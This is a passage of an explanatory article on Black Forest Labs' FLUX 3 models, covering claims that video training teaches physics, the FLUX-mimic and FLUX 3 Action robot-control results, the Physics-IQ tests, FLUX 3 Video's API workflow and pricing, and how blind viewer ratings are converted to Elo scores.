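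The small Self-Flow experiments in March give this some support, because models trained on three modalities produced better video than models trained on video alone. The FLUX 3 announcement doesn't include this comparison for the large model. Sound makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p clip, so any improvement it brings to the picture has to come from a very small part of the data.

Black Forest Labs makes a bolder claim about video alone, writing that a generator has "no choice but to learn contact, motion, weight, cause and effect", because a mistake in any of them looks wrong. But training only rewards a small prediction error on clips like those in the training set, and a network might achieve that by storing many typical movements, such as how milk usually pours and how doors usually close. On everyday scenes, this network would produce much the same clips as one that had learned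 some physics. The two would differ when something unusual happens, or when a robot has to act on the prediction.

### What BFL has disclosed about the training

Video prediction took over 95% of the computing. For it, Black Forest Labs (BFL) reports using tens of millions of hours of general video and hundreds of thousands of hours of manipulation footage, which shows people or robots handling objects. Accounts differ on whether the larger figure includes the manipulation footage. Air Street Press's *FLUX 3: from video generation to robot control*, published by an investor in BFL, includes it, while Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, a third-party guide, adds it on top. Either way, manipulation footage is roughly 1% of the total, but that is still a large amount of material on the skill BFL later tested with robots.

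The same guide lists what BFL left out in July: the number of parameters, the design of the encoder and decoder, how attention is arranged inside the network, and where the training videos came from and how BFL filtered them. Without knowing the data sources, people outside the company can't be sure that a scene used to test the claim about physics is absent from the training data.

BFL's accounts also differ on whether robot actions were part of the joint training. The press release, *Black Forest Labs Unveils FLUX 3* (2026), lists action prediction among the jointly learned modalities. The announcement lists images, video and audio, and presents action prediction as an extension. The robot post fits the announcement better, because it describes adding actions to a training run already under way.

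### Adding robot actions during training

Black Forest Labs reasoned that robot actions, which are short lists of numbers, resemble sound because both contain little data and are closely tied to what the camera sees. If the model already represents the physical process, it should only have to learn how the new numbers relate to it. BFL therefore expected quality to drop briefly and then recover fully.

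The company tested this by adding action prediction to a large training run and having people rate the model's clips as training went on. Ratings fell by up to 10%, both for clips made from text and for those made from a starting image. After 3,500 training steps, the ratings had returned to their earlier level and the model could also predict actions.

This is good evidence that the two tasks can share a network without lasting harm to video. That result was uncertain because giving video more weight made images worse in the Self-Flow experiments with 625 million parameters. FLUX 3 evidently has more capacity than the models in those experiments.

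The recovery is weaker evidence that actions and video draw on the same knowledge, because a large network with spare capacity might recover just as quickly after learning something unrelated. BFL could check this by repeating the run with the action labels shuffled between clips, so that they no longer match the video. If ratings recovered equally fast, the recovery would not be evidence of shared knowledge. BFL also compared the ratings only with those from before the change, not with those of a model trained on video alone for the same 3,500 steps, which might have improved. The test also doesn't measure how good the predicted actions were, and BFL points to robots for evidence of that.

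### How FLUX-mimic turns video prediction into movement

BFL has taken two approaches to robot control. The first builds action prediction into FLUX 3 itself. The second uses the trained video network as a backbone, the base for a more specialised model. FLUX-mimic is the first result of the second approach.

The method comes from an earlier mimic system, which *mimic-video* (2025) describes. It works in four steps:

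1. The cameras supply a picture of the scene, and an operator gives an instruction in words.
2. The video backbone begins to predict how the scene will continue if the robot carries out the instruction.
3. The system takes the features from a middle layer of the backbone, without finishing the video.
4. A much smaller network, the action decoder, converts these features into the robot's next movements.

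The decoder acts as an inverse dynamics model, working out the movements that would produce a given change in the scene. This is easier than planning a task from scratch. If the backbone's features already indicate that the gripper will close around a cable, the decoder only has to find the joint movements that make this happen. Because the backbone does the predicting, *mimic-video* could leave it frozen and use the scarce robot recordings to train only the decoder.

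Skipping the finished video also saves time. A single pass through the network would produce only a blurry video, but the network's internal features seem to contain enough information about where hands and objects are heading. According to Air Street Press, FLUX-mimic needs one pass through the backbone for each group of movements. BFL says this pass can take less than 80 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for desktop computers. The full system, including sensors and motors, reacts in 101 milliseconds. All About Industries' *"FLUX-mimic" by Mimic Robotics* reports the same reaction time and adds that the system runs on site, without a permanent cloud connection.

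This design needs both good predictions and features from which the decoder can extract the relevant information. Black Forest Labs treats these as separate problems. A model could generate a perfect video of a falling ball while the cause of the fall is so entangled in its features that a small decoder can't extract it. This is BFL's main reason for training with Self-Flow. Hugging Face reports that in the chart accompanying the July announcement, average success on robot tasks was 71% with Self-Flow, compared with 42% with plain flow matching.

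### Results on real robots and at Audi

mimic tested a preview version on kitting, the job of sorting parts into trays for later assembly, with soft parts that bend when a gripper takes hold of them. FLUX-mimic succeeded in 95% of attempts without any training on that specific task. A version of π0.5, a widely used robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence, reached 55% after training on the same mix of data. A third model, with heavy training on this very task, reached 70%.

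In another experiment, which Air Street Press rightly considers more revealing, mimic froze each model's backbone so that only the action decoder could learn. FLUX-mimic remained competitive, while π0.5 completed no tasks. The features FLUX 3 had learned from video were thus already useful for handling objects. According to mimic, the backbones of π0.5 and similar models learn from still images with text, so they have to learn motion from robot recordings.

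mimic ran both tests itself, and Air Street's account doesn't give the number of attempts. The frozen backbone had also seen hundreds of thousands of hours of hands and grippers at work. Its success shows that watching manipulation helps with manipulation. It is less clear that general video, which made up about 99% of the footage, taught the model anything that carries over.

Audi's Production Lab has tried the system on sorting parts into trays, pressing electronic control units into tight fixtures, assembling components, and handling seals and cables. In one demonstration, the robot arm misses a grasp, corrects itself and completes the task. Conventional robots repeat programmed movements, so they have difficulty with flexible parts such as rubber seals, whose shape varies each time.

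In February 2026, five months before FLUX-mimic was announced, RoboHorizon's *Audi Deploys AI-Powered Robotic Hands on Its Production Line* (2026) reported that a two-armed mimic robot was already fitting sealing strips for Audi. To show that FLUX 3 improved the robot's work, mimic would therefore have to compare the old and new software on the same task.

The companies also describe the project's stage differently. Christoph Schneider of the Production Lab speaks of "testing and deploying" FLUX-mimic. In Robotics 24/7's *mimic robotics introduces FLUX-mimic, bringing frontier Video-Action Models to Audi factory floor* (2026), mimic's co-founder Stephan-Daniel Gravert says the company wants to prove the system on real production lines, which suggests that it has not yet done so.

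FLUX-mimic's practical appeal is that it needs little robot data. People usually collect this data by steering a robot through a task again and again, which is slow and expensive. mimic says that as little as 30 minutes of data can be enough to adapt FLUX-mimic to a new task, depending on the task's difficulty, where earlier methods needed 30 hours or more. That would be a 60-fold reduction, but it compares the new system's best case with typical figures for the old ones. *mimic-video* had reported a tenfold reduction.

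### FLUX 3 Action and the RoboLab-120 benchmark

Outsiders could not check any of these results because neither FLUX 3 nor FLUX-mimic was available for download. On 22 September, BFL partly changed this by releasing FLUX 3 Action, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters and open weights. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes it as a world action model, which predicts upcoming video frames and the robot's movements together. FLUX-mimic instead reads movements from an unfinished video prediction. To build FLUX 3 Action, BFL trained the FLUX 3 backbone jointly on video and actions, then adapted it to a particular robot.

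BFL measured the result on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks that NVIDIA hosts. *RoboLab* (2026) explains that in many older benchmarks the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so success rates soon approach 100% and no longer separate good models from better ones. RoboLab instead tests models trained on data from real robots, with none from the simulator. Its tasks test whether a model can recognise objects, understand relations such as "left of", and carry out procedures with several steps. A model might have to select an object, stack several, or turn one the right way up.

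Each model makes ten attempts at each task, which gives 1,200 attempts in all. The success rate counts only completed tasks, and a separate score gives partial credit. These were the standings that BFL published with its release:

| Model | Type | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action | World action model | 7 billion | 42.92% |
| OASIS WAM | Language model plus world action model | not disclosed | 39.0% |
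| Cosmos 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | World action model | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action model | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | World action model | 14 billion | 25.7% |
| Cosmos 3 Edge (NVIDIA) | World action model | 4 billion | 22.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 (NVIDIA) | Vision-language-action model | 3 billion | 7.2% |

A vision-language-action model turns pictures and instructions directly into movements, without predicting video. The top three entries all predict video, which supports BFL's argument. But π0.5, a vision-language-action model, beats two world action models that also predict video, one of them four times its size, so video prediction doesn't guarantee a better robot.

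FLUX 3 Action did best but still failed more than half of the 1,200 attempts. It completed 515, about 47 more than OASIS WAM and 73 more than Cosmos 3 Nano. Chance could shift each result by around 1.4 percentage points in either direction (one standard error), so the lead over Cosmos is solid, and the lead over OASIS is probably real but less certain.

BFL also released faster versions. It trained one to reproduce the result of classifier-free guidance with one prediction per step instead of two. This version scored 42.2%, almost as much as the leaderboard entry. On NVIDIA's B200 chip, it needs 0.048 seconds of computing for each second of robot motion, compared with 0.150 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.032 for π0.5. Another version, which takes a single step instead of several, needs 0.015 seconds and scored about 38%, still above Cosmos.

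A simulator only approximates friction and contact, so tests on real arms carry more weight. Le Fil IA, a French news site whose articles are written by AI agents, reports a blind comparison by Positronic Robotics in *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026). FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, Cosmos 3 Nano in 27 and π0.5 in 13. Both world action models did much better than π0.5 on the tested tasks, but a difference of one success is too small to rank FLUX 3 Action above Cosmos. The results therefore only partly support Le Fil IA's claim that they confirm the simulated ranking.

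The lead on RoboLab didn't last long. In October, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reported a success rate of 57.1% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general reasoning model, which beat every specialised model in the table above. GPT-6 Astra wasn't designed to generate video or control robots, so video prediction is evidently not the only way to acquire the knowledge these tasks require.

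It may still be the better way for some of them. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports results by task difficulty for a different reasoning model, which learned to control robots by trial and error in simulators. That model beat Cosmos 3 Nano on the 64 simple and 39 moderate tasks. On the 17 complex tasks, Cosmos succeeded in 25.3% of attempts and the reasoning model in 13.2%. DreamZero, another world action model, succeeded in 14.1%, so not all world action models share Cosmos's advantage.

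BFL sees reasoning models more as complements than as competitors. They plan well but are too large and slow to control a robot arm from moment to moment, so BFL combined them with FLUX 3 Action, which carries out the plan. BFL calculates that the combination achieved up to 54% more successes per dollar.

### Do video models learn physics or imitate appearances?

Robot tests measure physical knowledge indirectly, since a robot can fail because of a poor decoder or succeed because it has practised similar movements. Other researchers have tested video generators directly. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) set out the dispute in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* and built a test, Physics-IQ, to settle it.

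BFL argues that a model can learn physics from video because reliably predicting the next frame requires some knowledge of how things fall, collide and flow. Language models support this argument by analogy, since they acquire broad abilities from the equally simple task of predicting the next piece of text.

Sceptics reply that a video model learns passively. A child who pushes over a tower of blocks learns what the push does, but the model is only trained on footage where pushes and falling towers appear together, and it can't test what happens when one occurs without the other. This makes it very hard for the model to distinguish causes from coincidences. With enough footage, it can still produce realistic clips by reproducing common patterns.

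Physics-IQ separates the two possibilities with scenes in which the common pattern gives the wrong answer. In one, a row of dominoes falls as usual. In another, a rubber duck stands in the middle of the row, so the dominoes behind it should stay upright. Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 such experiments with solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnets, each twice with three cameras, which gave 396 eight-second videos. The model receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that part, usually with a written description of the scene, and must generate the next five seconds.

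The score depends on where, when and how much things move, and on how closely the pixels match the real recording. The simplest of the four measures divides the area in which both videos contain movement by the area in which at least one does:

overlap = |real ∩ generated| / |real ∪ generated|

Suppose movement covers 100 squares of the real video and 80 of the generated one, and 60 of those squares are in both. Movement covers 120 different squares in total, so the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. Two real recordings of the same experiment never match exactly. If their overlap is 0.8, a model can't be expected to do better, so 0.5 counts as 0.5/0.8, or 62.5% of what is possible.

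The best of the eight model versions scored 29.5%, on a scale where a second real recording would score 100%. The models included OpenAI's Sora and Stable Video Diffusion, which BFL's founders had helped develop. More important for FLUX 3, physical understanding was unrelated to visual realism. Clips could look convincing and still be wrong about what happens next, which contradicts the idea that physical mistakes always look wrong.

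These models are now old, and the test had faults of its own. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the 198 videos used for scoring, together with two members of the original team. They found unclear prompts for 69 of them, including descriptions that did not match what happened, and irrelevant movement in 59. They corrected both and changed the formula so that every video counts equally:

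score = ¼ · (r₄/v₄ + v₁/r₁ + v₂/r₂ + v₃/r₃)

Here v₁ to v₃ are the three measures of overlap between the generated and the real video, and v₄ is the pixel error. r₁ to r₄ are the same quantities for the two real recordings. Each ratio is capped at 1. The pixel ratio is inverted because a smaller error is better.

The corrections considerably changed the ranking of six newer models. The agreement between the old and new rankings was 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1 (Kendall's tau), which means about four of the 15 pairs of models changed order. So the original test is a poor guide to which model understands more. Bad prompts probably aren't the only reason for the low scores, since about two thirds of the prompts were clear.

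Even after the corrections, a model that receives only a single frame can generate a physically possible continuation and still lose points for its timing. One frame of a tipping domino, for example, doesn't show how fast the domino is moving. The test also doesn't cover sound, so it can't be used to check BFL's idea that sound and picture constrain each other.

More recent generators also score poorly on a broader test of reasoning. In a 2026 benchmark covering four kinds of reasoning, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 led with an overall score of 39.8, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*. No open model scored above 17.9. Viewers in BFL's July ratings rated Seedance 2.0 about level with FLUX 3, so a model can be popular with viewers and still often make reasoning errors. Neither this benchmark nor the two Physics-IQ studies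 included FLUX 3.

BFL's best reply is that the backbone was frozen. If FLUX 3 had learned only how things look, a small decoder could not have found working robot movements in its features, and a robot in a real factory can't succeed just by looking plausible. *PhysForce* provides evidence for the other side. Rewards for physical consistency made clips from several generators more plausible, so ordinary training on video had not taught those generators all the physics they could learn.

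The sceptics' best evidence from robotics is an experiment in NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, which compares two versions of Cosmos 3 that received the same robot data, training recipe and computing power. One started from the base model, and the other from a model that had also learned from actions in many different settings. The base version scored 28.1% on RoboLab, almost the same as π0.5, which doesn't predict video. The version with the additional action training scored 36.8%. NVIDIA credits the model's design, but both versions were Cosmos 3 models, and the difference between them was their earlier training on actions.

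Recorded actions supply what the sceptics say passive video lacks, because each one pairs a deliberate intervention with its result. BFL trained FLUX 3 Action jointly on video and actions before adapting it to a robot, so its 42.92% can't be credited to video alone. There is less reason to credit FLUX 3 Video with physical knowledge than FLUX 3 Action. FLUX 3 Video's users can expect poured milk and closing doors to look right, because the training footage must contain many examples, but they should check more carefully when a scene depends on an unusual cause, like the duck among the dominoes.

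## 4 August 2026: what FLUX 3 Video does and how a clip is made

Black Forest Labs (BFL) opened FLUX 3 Video to all developers on 4 August, twelve days after early access began. Developers can use BFL's own API or a reseller. BFL calls the release an "initial version", and it does less than the company described in July. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3* reported that month that the model could use pictures as visual references and carry a character from an existing clip into a new scene. The August release has neither feature. A user can fix an image as a frame of the video but can't supply a photograph just to show what someone looks like. BFL listed references among its next additions and still marked them "Soon" in November.

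### From request to finished clip

A clip takes too long to generate for the server to return it at once, so a program has to submit a job and collect the result later. Black Forest Labs' *Video*, the documentation page from the launch, shows how this works with the prompt "a fox running through dawn mist":

1. The program sends the prompt, the mode (here text-to-video) and any settings to BFL's server.
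2. The server returns an identifier and a web address for the job.
3. The program checks that address every two seconds.
4. Once the status is "Ready", the reply contains a link to an MP4 file with picture and sound.

If an error occurs, or BFL's content filters block the request or the finished clip, the status shows that instead. Comfy, which makes software for running image and video models, also lists the statuses "Reasoning" and "Generating" for jobs in progress. Users have about two hours to download the finished clip before BFL's link expires.

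Making a clip can take minutes. The reseller Segmind gives a time of about 111 seconds for the single step of turning a draft into a finished clip in its *FLUX 3 Draft Enhance*.

The fox example leaves most settings at their defaults, which are 720p, sound on, and length and shape chosen automatically. The settings don't include the seed, the number that determines the random noise generation starts from, so sending the same request twice should produce two different clips. Draft mode, described below, is the way to get the same clip again.

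### How the prompt changes before generation

According to Runware's *FLUX 3 Video*, a guide by another reseller, the system interprets and expands every prompt before passing it to the generator. It keeps what the user specified and fills in missing details, such as lighting, background, ambient sounds or a person's skin tone. The "Reasoning" status probably covers this step.

The prompt "a woman waits at a bus stop" doesn't specify her age, the weather, the time of day, the camera position or the street sounds, so the system has to supply them. Black Forest Labs presents prompt length as the user's choice, saying that short prompts can produce surprising results and longer ones produce more precise results. If the bus stop appears at sunset and the user wanted an overcast morning, Runware recommends adding only that detail and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The response that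 Comfy documents has no field for the expanded prompt, so users have to work out from the clip what the system added.

Without camera instructions, the picture tends to drift slightly, which often surprises users. Runware advises those who want a still frame to ask for a camera "locked at eye level".

Adding detail to a prompt helps only up to a point. Runware accepts prompts of up to 10,000 characters but warns that details start to drop out after a few hundred words. It says five to ten concrete moments work better than 40 adjectives. BFL suggests two or three actions for a five-second clip and treats the first prompt as a starting point for several rounds of changes. Draft mode exists because the cost of each attempt matters when a clip takes several.

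### What "real-time grounding" might mean

BFL also says in its release post that the model combines world knowledge from training with "real-time grounding", and recommends it for documentaries and short educational videos. The post doesn't define "real-time grounding", and resellers use "grounding" in two different ways.

Artlist describes grounding as a setting that keeps a shot's physics, materials and scale plausible. It is on by default, and Artlist suggests turning it off for surreal scenes. In Runware's *FLUX.2 [max]*, grounding means live web search, which BFL's December 2025 image model uses to base pictures on current information.

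Web search fits BFL's wording better, because the post contrasts grounding with knowledge from training, and a model doesn't need up-to-date information to show how a ball falls. But BFL's launch documentation has no setting for either kind of grounding, and the clip comes without a list of sources, so anyone who uses FLUX 3 Video for a documentary has to check the facts separately.

### Starting from text, images or existing footage

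Each request uses one mode. Text-to-video needs only a prompt. Image-to-video also takes between one and ten keyframes, images that become actual frames of the clip:

- One image becomes the opening frame.
- Two images become the first and last frames, and the model generates the movement between them.
- Up to ten images can each have a set time, like the panels of a storyboard.

One of BFL's examples shows a seed growing into a tree over ten seconds, with a picture of the seed at 0 seconds, a sapling at 4.5 and the full-grown tree at 10. Users can also send three or more images without times, and the system spaces them evenly. Comfy notes that users must set the clip's length in that case.

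BFL has not published how FLUX 3 uses keyframes. One simple way would be to keep the keyframes' tokens free of noise while the network removes noise from all the others. The network could then use attention to draw on the keyframes on both sides when generating the frames in between.

The reseller fal's *How to use FLUX 3* advises against generating a clip's first and last frames separately, because the two images will show slightly different people in slightly different rooms, and the model then has to turn one into the other during the clip. fal instead makes the first image and edits it to produce the second. In one of its examples, a man in an alley turns into a wolf-like creature, and fal kept the street lamp, the rain and the camera position the same in both images.

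The remaining mode, video continuation, extends existing footage. The user supplies up to four seconds of video with sound and describes what should happen next. The video shows motion that a single keyframe can't, such as how fast a car is going or which way the camera is turning. The sound lets the model continue a line of dialogue or a piece of music into the new footage.

fal accepts uploads longer than four seconds, up to a limit of 15, but says the model works from the end of the clip. It therefore recommends writing the prompt from the last moment onwards and describing the light and lens again to make the join less noticeable. In its example, fal added eight seconds to a ten-second scene of a jet taking off from an aircraft carrier.

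### Several shots, speech and lettering

One clip can contain several shots. According to Runware, the user marks each change of shot by writing "HARD CUT" in the prompt, and there is no setting for the number of shots. BFL's example fits three shots into ten seconds: a desert highway from the air, a close-up of the driver, and the car disappearing into the heat haze, all with the same music. Runware recommends 12 to 18 seconds for a clip with three cuts so that each shot has time to register.

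Generating the shots together helps keep them consistent, because attention can connect the driver's face in one shot with the same face in a later one. Clips generated separately don't have this connection. BFL still recommends describing a person in identical words for every shot, which suggests that consistency isn't automatic.

For dialogue, the user puts the spoken line in quotation marks, and the character speaks it with matching lip movements. BFL names 13 languages "and more":

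- English (in several dialects), German, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian
- Russian and Turkish
- Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian
- Hindi and Punjabi

The release post includes sample clips but no accuracy figures for any language, so a company that needs dialogue in Punjabi, for example, should have a native speaker check it.

FLUX 3 Video can also generate text within the scene, such as titles, shop signs and news name captions. This is harder in a video than in a picture because each letter has to keep its shape while the camera or the sign moves. fal warns that a video model may add unwanted subtitles to a spoken line, and follows BFL's practice of ending such prompts with an instruction against on-screen text.

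### Length, frame size and the "native 1080p" error

A clip can last any whole number of seconds from 5 to 20, at 24 frames a second. With the automatic setting, the system picks a length that suits the action in the prompt. This is convenient for trying out ideas but not for a six-second advertisement. Users can choose among seven frame shapes, and Runware lists the exact size in pixels for each:

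| Shape | Size at 720p | Size at 1080p |
|---|---|---|
| 9:16 (upright) | 704 × 1,280 | 1,088 × 1,920 |
| 3:4 | 800 × 1,088 | 1,216 × 1,632 |
| 1:1 (square) | 960 × 960 | 1,440 × 1,440 |
| 4:3 | 1,088 × 800 | 1,632 × 1,216 |
| 16:9 (widescreen) | 1,280 × 704 | 1,920 × 1,088 |
| 2:1 | 1,344 × 672 | 2,016 × 1,024 |
| 21:9 | 1,440 × 608 | 2,176 × 928 |

A widescreen "720p" clip is 704 pixels high. The November version of Black Forest Labs' *Video* says every dimension must be a multiple of 32. Since 720 is 22.5 times 32, BFL uses 22 times 32, or 704. The 1080p version is 1,088 pixels high for the same reason, and users who need exactly 1,080 have to crop it.

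The model generates every clip at 720p. If the user asks for 1080p, a second model, the video upsampler, enlarges the result. BFL's release post described this as "Full HD output via upscaling", and the later documentation confirms that the shot is identical at both sizes. Some press reports got this wrong, including *FLUX 3视频AI生成模型上线* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, whose headline describes the output as "native 1080p".

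A widescreen 1080p frame has about 2.3 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and the upsampler infers the added detail. It can make hair or fabric look sharper, but it can't recover the true features of a distant face, because the first model never generated them. Runware recommends 720p for social media and 1080p only for large screens, where the difference is easier to see.

### Draft mode

A draft is a quick 720p preview. It comes with a draft cache, an encrypted file containing the original prompt, images and settings. Sending this file back produces the same shot at full quality. According to fal's *Flux 3 Draft Enhance*, the second run uses the same seed and keeps the same motion.

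BFL doesn't explain why drafts are cheaper. Drafts may take fewer steps to turn noise into video. Layout usually settles in the early steps, so a short run could show where everything will be while leaving the fine detail rough.

The finishing step doesn't accept a new prompt, so if the actor in the draft turns left instead of right, the user has to make another draft. The finished clip keeps the draft's composition and movement, but lettering and small details may change because the full-quality run adds detail that the draft lacks.

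Resellers disagree about how long a draft remains usable. fal calls the cache "durable" and describes making drafts on Monday and finishing one on Wednesday. Runware says the link to it expires after about two hours, and Civitai, a site for sharing and running AI models, also warns against storing the link for long. They probably differ because of where each company stores the file. According to its documentation, Comfy accepts either a working link or the downloaded file, so users who want to decide later can avoid the expiry by downloading the cache immediately.

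### What a clip costs

BFL charges for each second of finished video, with sound included. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available* gives these launch prices:

| Input | Draft (720p) | Full quality, 720p | Full quality, 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or images | $0.06 | $0.17 | $0.29 |
| Existing footage (continuation) | $0.12 | $0.41 | $0.53 |

fal charges exactly the same, and OpenRouter's *FLUX 3 Video*, a listing on a marketplace for AI models, also starts at $0.17.

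In both rows, going from 720p to 1080p adds $0.12 a second. A fixed surcharge would make sense if 1080p video is generated at 720p and then upscaled. By the earlier estimate, generating directly at 1080p would need about five times as many comparisons between tokens, so it would probably cost much more.

Suppose a user wants a ten-second clip at 1080p and needs four attempts to get it right. Four drafts at $0.06 a second cost $2.40, and finishing the best one at fal's rate of $0.29 a second adds $2.90, for a total of $5.30. Four full renders at 1080p would cost $11.60. Even at 720p, four full renders would cost $6.80, more than drafting first and finishing one clip at 1080p.

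Drafting first costs more if the first attempt succeeds ($3.50 instead of $2.90) but less if you need two ($4.10 instead of $5.80).

Drafting a continuation first is cheaper than ordering it directly at 1080p, even on the first attempt. fal charges $0.12 a second for the draft and $0.29 a second to finish it in 1080p, for a total of $0.41. Ordering directly costs $0.53 a second at 1080p and $0.41 at 720p. fal recommends drafting every continuation for this reason.

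Long continuous scenes are expensive either way. Three separate 20-second clips at 720p cost $10.20, while one continuous minute, made from a 20-second clip and two 20-second continuations, costs $3.40 + $16.40 = $19.80 without drafts. BFL doesn't explain the higher rate for continuations. The model also has to process the supplied footage, but four extra seconds seem too little to explain the whole difference.

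Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed rivals' prices per minute of video in August. FLUX 3 Video was not yet on the list, so its per-minute prices here are the launch price per second multiplied by 60.

| Model | Developer | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Video, draft | BFL | $3.60 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | $6.00 |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | $7.80 |
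| Seedance 2.0, 720p | ByteDance | $9.07 |
| FLUX 3 Video, 720p | BFL | $10.20 |
| Kling 3.0, 720p | KlingAI | $15.60 |
| FLUX 3 Video, 1080p | BFL | $17.40 |
| Kling 3.0, 1080p | KlingAI | $20.16 |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | $24.00 |

At 720p, FLUX 3 Video costs 70% more than Gemini Omni Flash and 12% more than Seedance 2.0, but about a third less than Kling 3.0. At 1080p, it is cheaper than Kling and Veo 3.1. Before the release, MindStudio, which sells an app-building tool, reported that FLUX 3 would probably cost less than Seedance, but this turned out to be wrong for Seedance 2.0 at full quality.

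The price comparison is approximate. Artificial Analysis describes its figures as prices for 1080p video, but some entries are labelled 720p, the highest resolution Gemini Omni Flash offers. VentureBeat reported in July that ByteDance had suspended the international rollout of Seedance 2.0 after film studios and Netflix threatened legal action over copyright, so Seedance's lower price was of little use to most Western companies.

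One request to Gemini Omni Flash produces at most 10 seconds of video, half the maximum for FLUX 3 Video. Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance released at about the same time as FLUX 3 Video, reaches 30 seconds. According to MindStudio, it also accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references. MindStudio ran the same prompts through Seedance and FLUX 3 Video and found that Seedance looked more photorealistic but had problems with coherence. In one clip, a jellyfish turned into something like crystals when the camera angle changed.

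### Documented weaknesses

Much of what is known about the model's weaknesses comes from companies that sell access to it. Their warnings are fairly credible because they have little reason to exaggerate faults that could put customers off, but they may leave out other faults.

Quiet scenes are the best-documented problem. Artlist reports that scenes with little movement often come out almost silent unless the prompt names a sound, such as "a single bell strike". BFL's prompting guide says that footsteps, impacts, rain and engines give the model clearer material than abstract scenes do. fal had similar doubts about a prompt that asked for a held breath and a very low note under a surfacing sea monster. This fits the way the model learns sound, since a breaking plate shows when a noise should occur and roughly what it should be, while a foggy lake could go with almost any sound or none.

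In early access, MindStudio found that image-to-video didn't consistently preserve the supplied images. It expected BFL to fix this before the wider release, so the finding is weak evidence about the August version. It's still worth comparing later frames with the original image when a product or face must match exactly.

There is less evidence about long clips. BFL's July ratings used ten-second clips, so they don't measure whether quality drops in the second half of a 20-second clip, when small errors in a face or object have had more time to grow.

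Chaining clips together also risks changing a character's appearance. BFL said in July that users could combine clips into sequences of several minutes, with visual references to keep characters consistent. But the August version has no such references, and each continuation starts from at most four seconds of footage. If a character leaves the picture five seconds before the join and returns later, only the prompt describes the character, and the model may generate a different face or coat. Keyframes can't solve this because they work only in image-to-video mode, and a request can use only one mode.

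A user can instead start a new image-to-video clip from a picture of the character, but this loses the motion and sound of the previous clip. For a sequence longer than 20 seconds, it is safer with the August version to plan a visible cut between clips, because viewers expect the angle to change at a cut, and to start each new clip from an image that shows the characters clearly.

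## August to November 2026: how viewers rated it against rival models

BFL called FLUX 3 Video "SOTA" (state of the art) in both text-to-video and image-to-video on the day it opened the model to developers, based on ratings it had collected itself. Arena and Artificial Analysis, two companies that rank AI models by people's votes, have since added the model to their rankings. Their results support BFL's claim much better for text-to-video than for image-to-video.

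### From votes to scores

In a blind comparison, viewers see two clips that different models made from the same prompt or picture, and pick the better one without knowing which model made which. This keeps them from favoring a famous name. In April 2026, a model called HappyHorse reached first place on Artificial Analysis before the public knew that the Chinese company Alibaba had built it, according to *Best AI Video Model in August 2026* (2026), a guide from invideo, which sells access to many of these models.

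For two models, the result is simply a win rate. But 20 models make 190 pairs, and some pairs will have few votes or none, so ranking companies calculate one score per model from all the votes together. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, Arena's coding ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model for this. It gives each model a strength s and assumes that A beats B with probability

P = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

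A computer then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. To turn a strength into an Elo score, it takes 400·log₁₀(s) and adds a constant. If A's score is d points higher than B's, the same formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 16-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.04)), or 52.3%. Conversely, a win rate of P corresponds to a lead of d = 400·log₁₀(P/(1 − P)) points, so a 52% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 14 points.

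Giving each system a single score assumes that viewers' preferences are consistent from one pair to the next. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C in about 69%. Real votes may not follow this pattern, for example if B has the best sound and C the best faces.

Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the expected win rates unchanged. In its August ranking of image-to-video models with sound, Artificial Analysis fixed an older ByteDance model at 1,000 points, and Kling 3.0 Pro, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, had 1,071. By October, Artificial Analysis had made Kling the reference point and fixed it at 1,000. Kling had not become worse, since ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 led it by 121 points both times, which gave Seedance an expected win rate of 67% against Kling. Scores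 from different companies' rankings can't be compared for the same reason.

### BFL's own ratings

For its July announcement, Black Forest Labs generated ten-second text-to-video clips at 720p with sound and reported the win rates below. The last column converts them into Elo gaps.

| Rival | What it is | FLUX 3's win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance's model, which accepts up to 12 reference files | 52% | 14 |
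| Gemini Omni Flash | Google's model for editing video by conversation | 52% | 14 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | Alibaba's model, known for dialogue | 57% | 49 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | Its predecessor | 59% | 63 |
| Kling v3 Pro | Kuaishou's model, with up to six shots per clip | 60% | 70 |
| Grok Imagine Video | Model from SpaceXAI, maker of the Grok chatbot | up to 69% | up to 139 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | Model from the American video company Runway | 77% | 210 |
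| Luma Ray 3.2 | Model from the American company Luma AI | 93% | 449 |

At 52%, FLUX 3 won only four more comparisons in every hundred than it lost. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96·√(0.25/n), where n is the number of comparisons, so it takes about 2,400 comparisons to reduce the margin to two percentage points and distinguish 52% from an even split. BFL did not say how many comparisons it ran, who the raters were or which prompts it used. The phrase "up to 69%" suggests that it had more than one figure for Grok and chose the highest.

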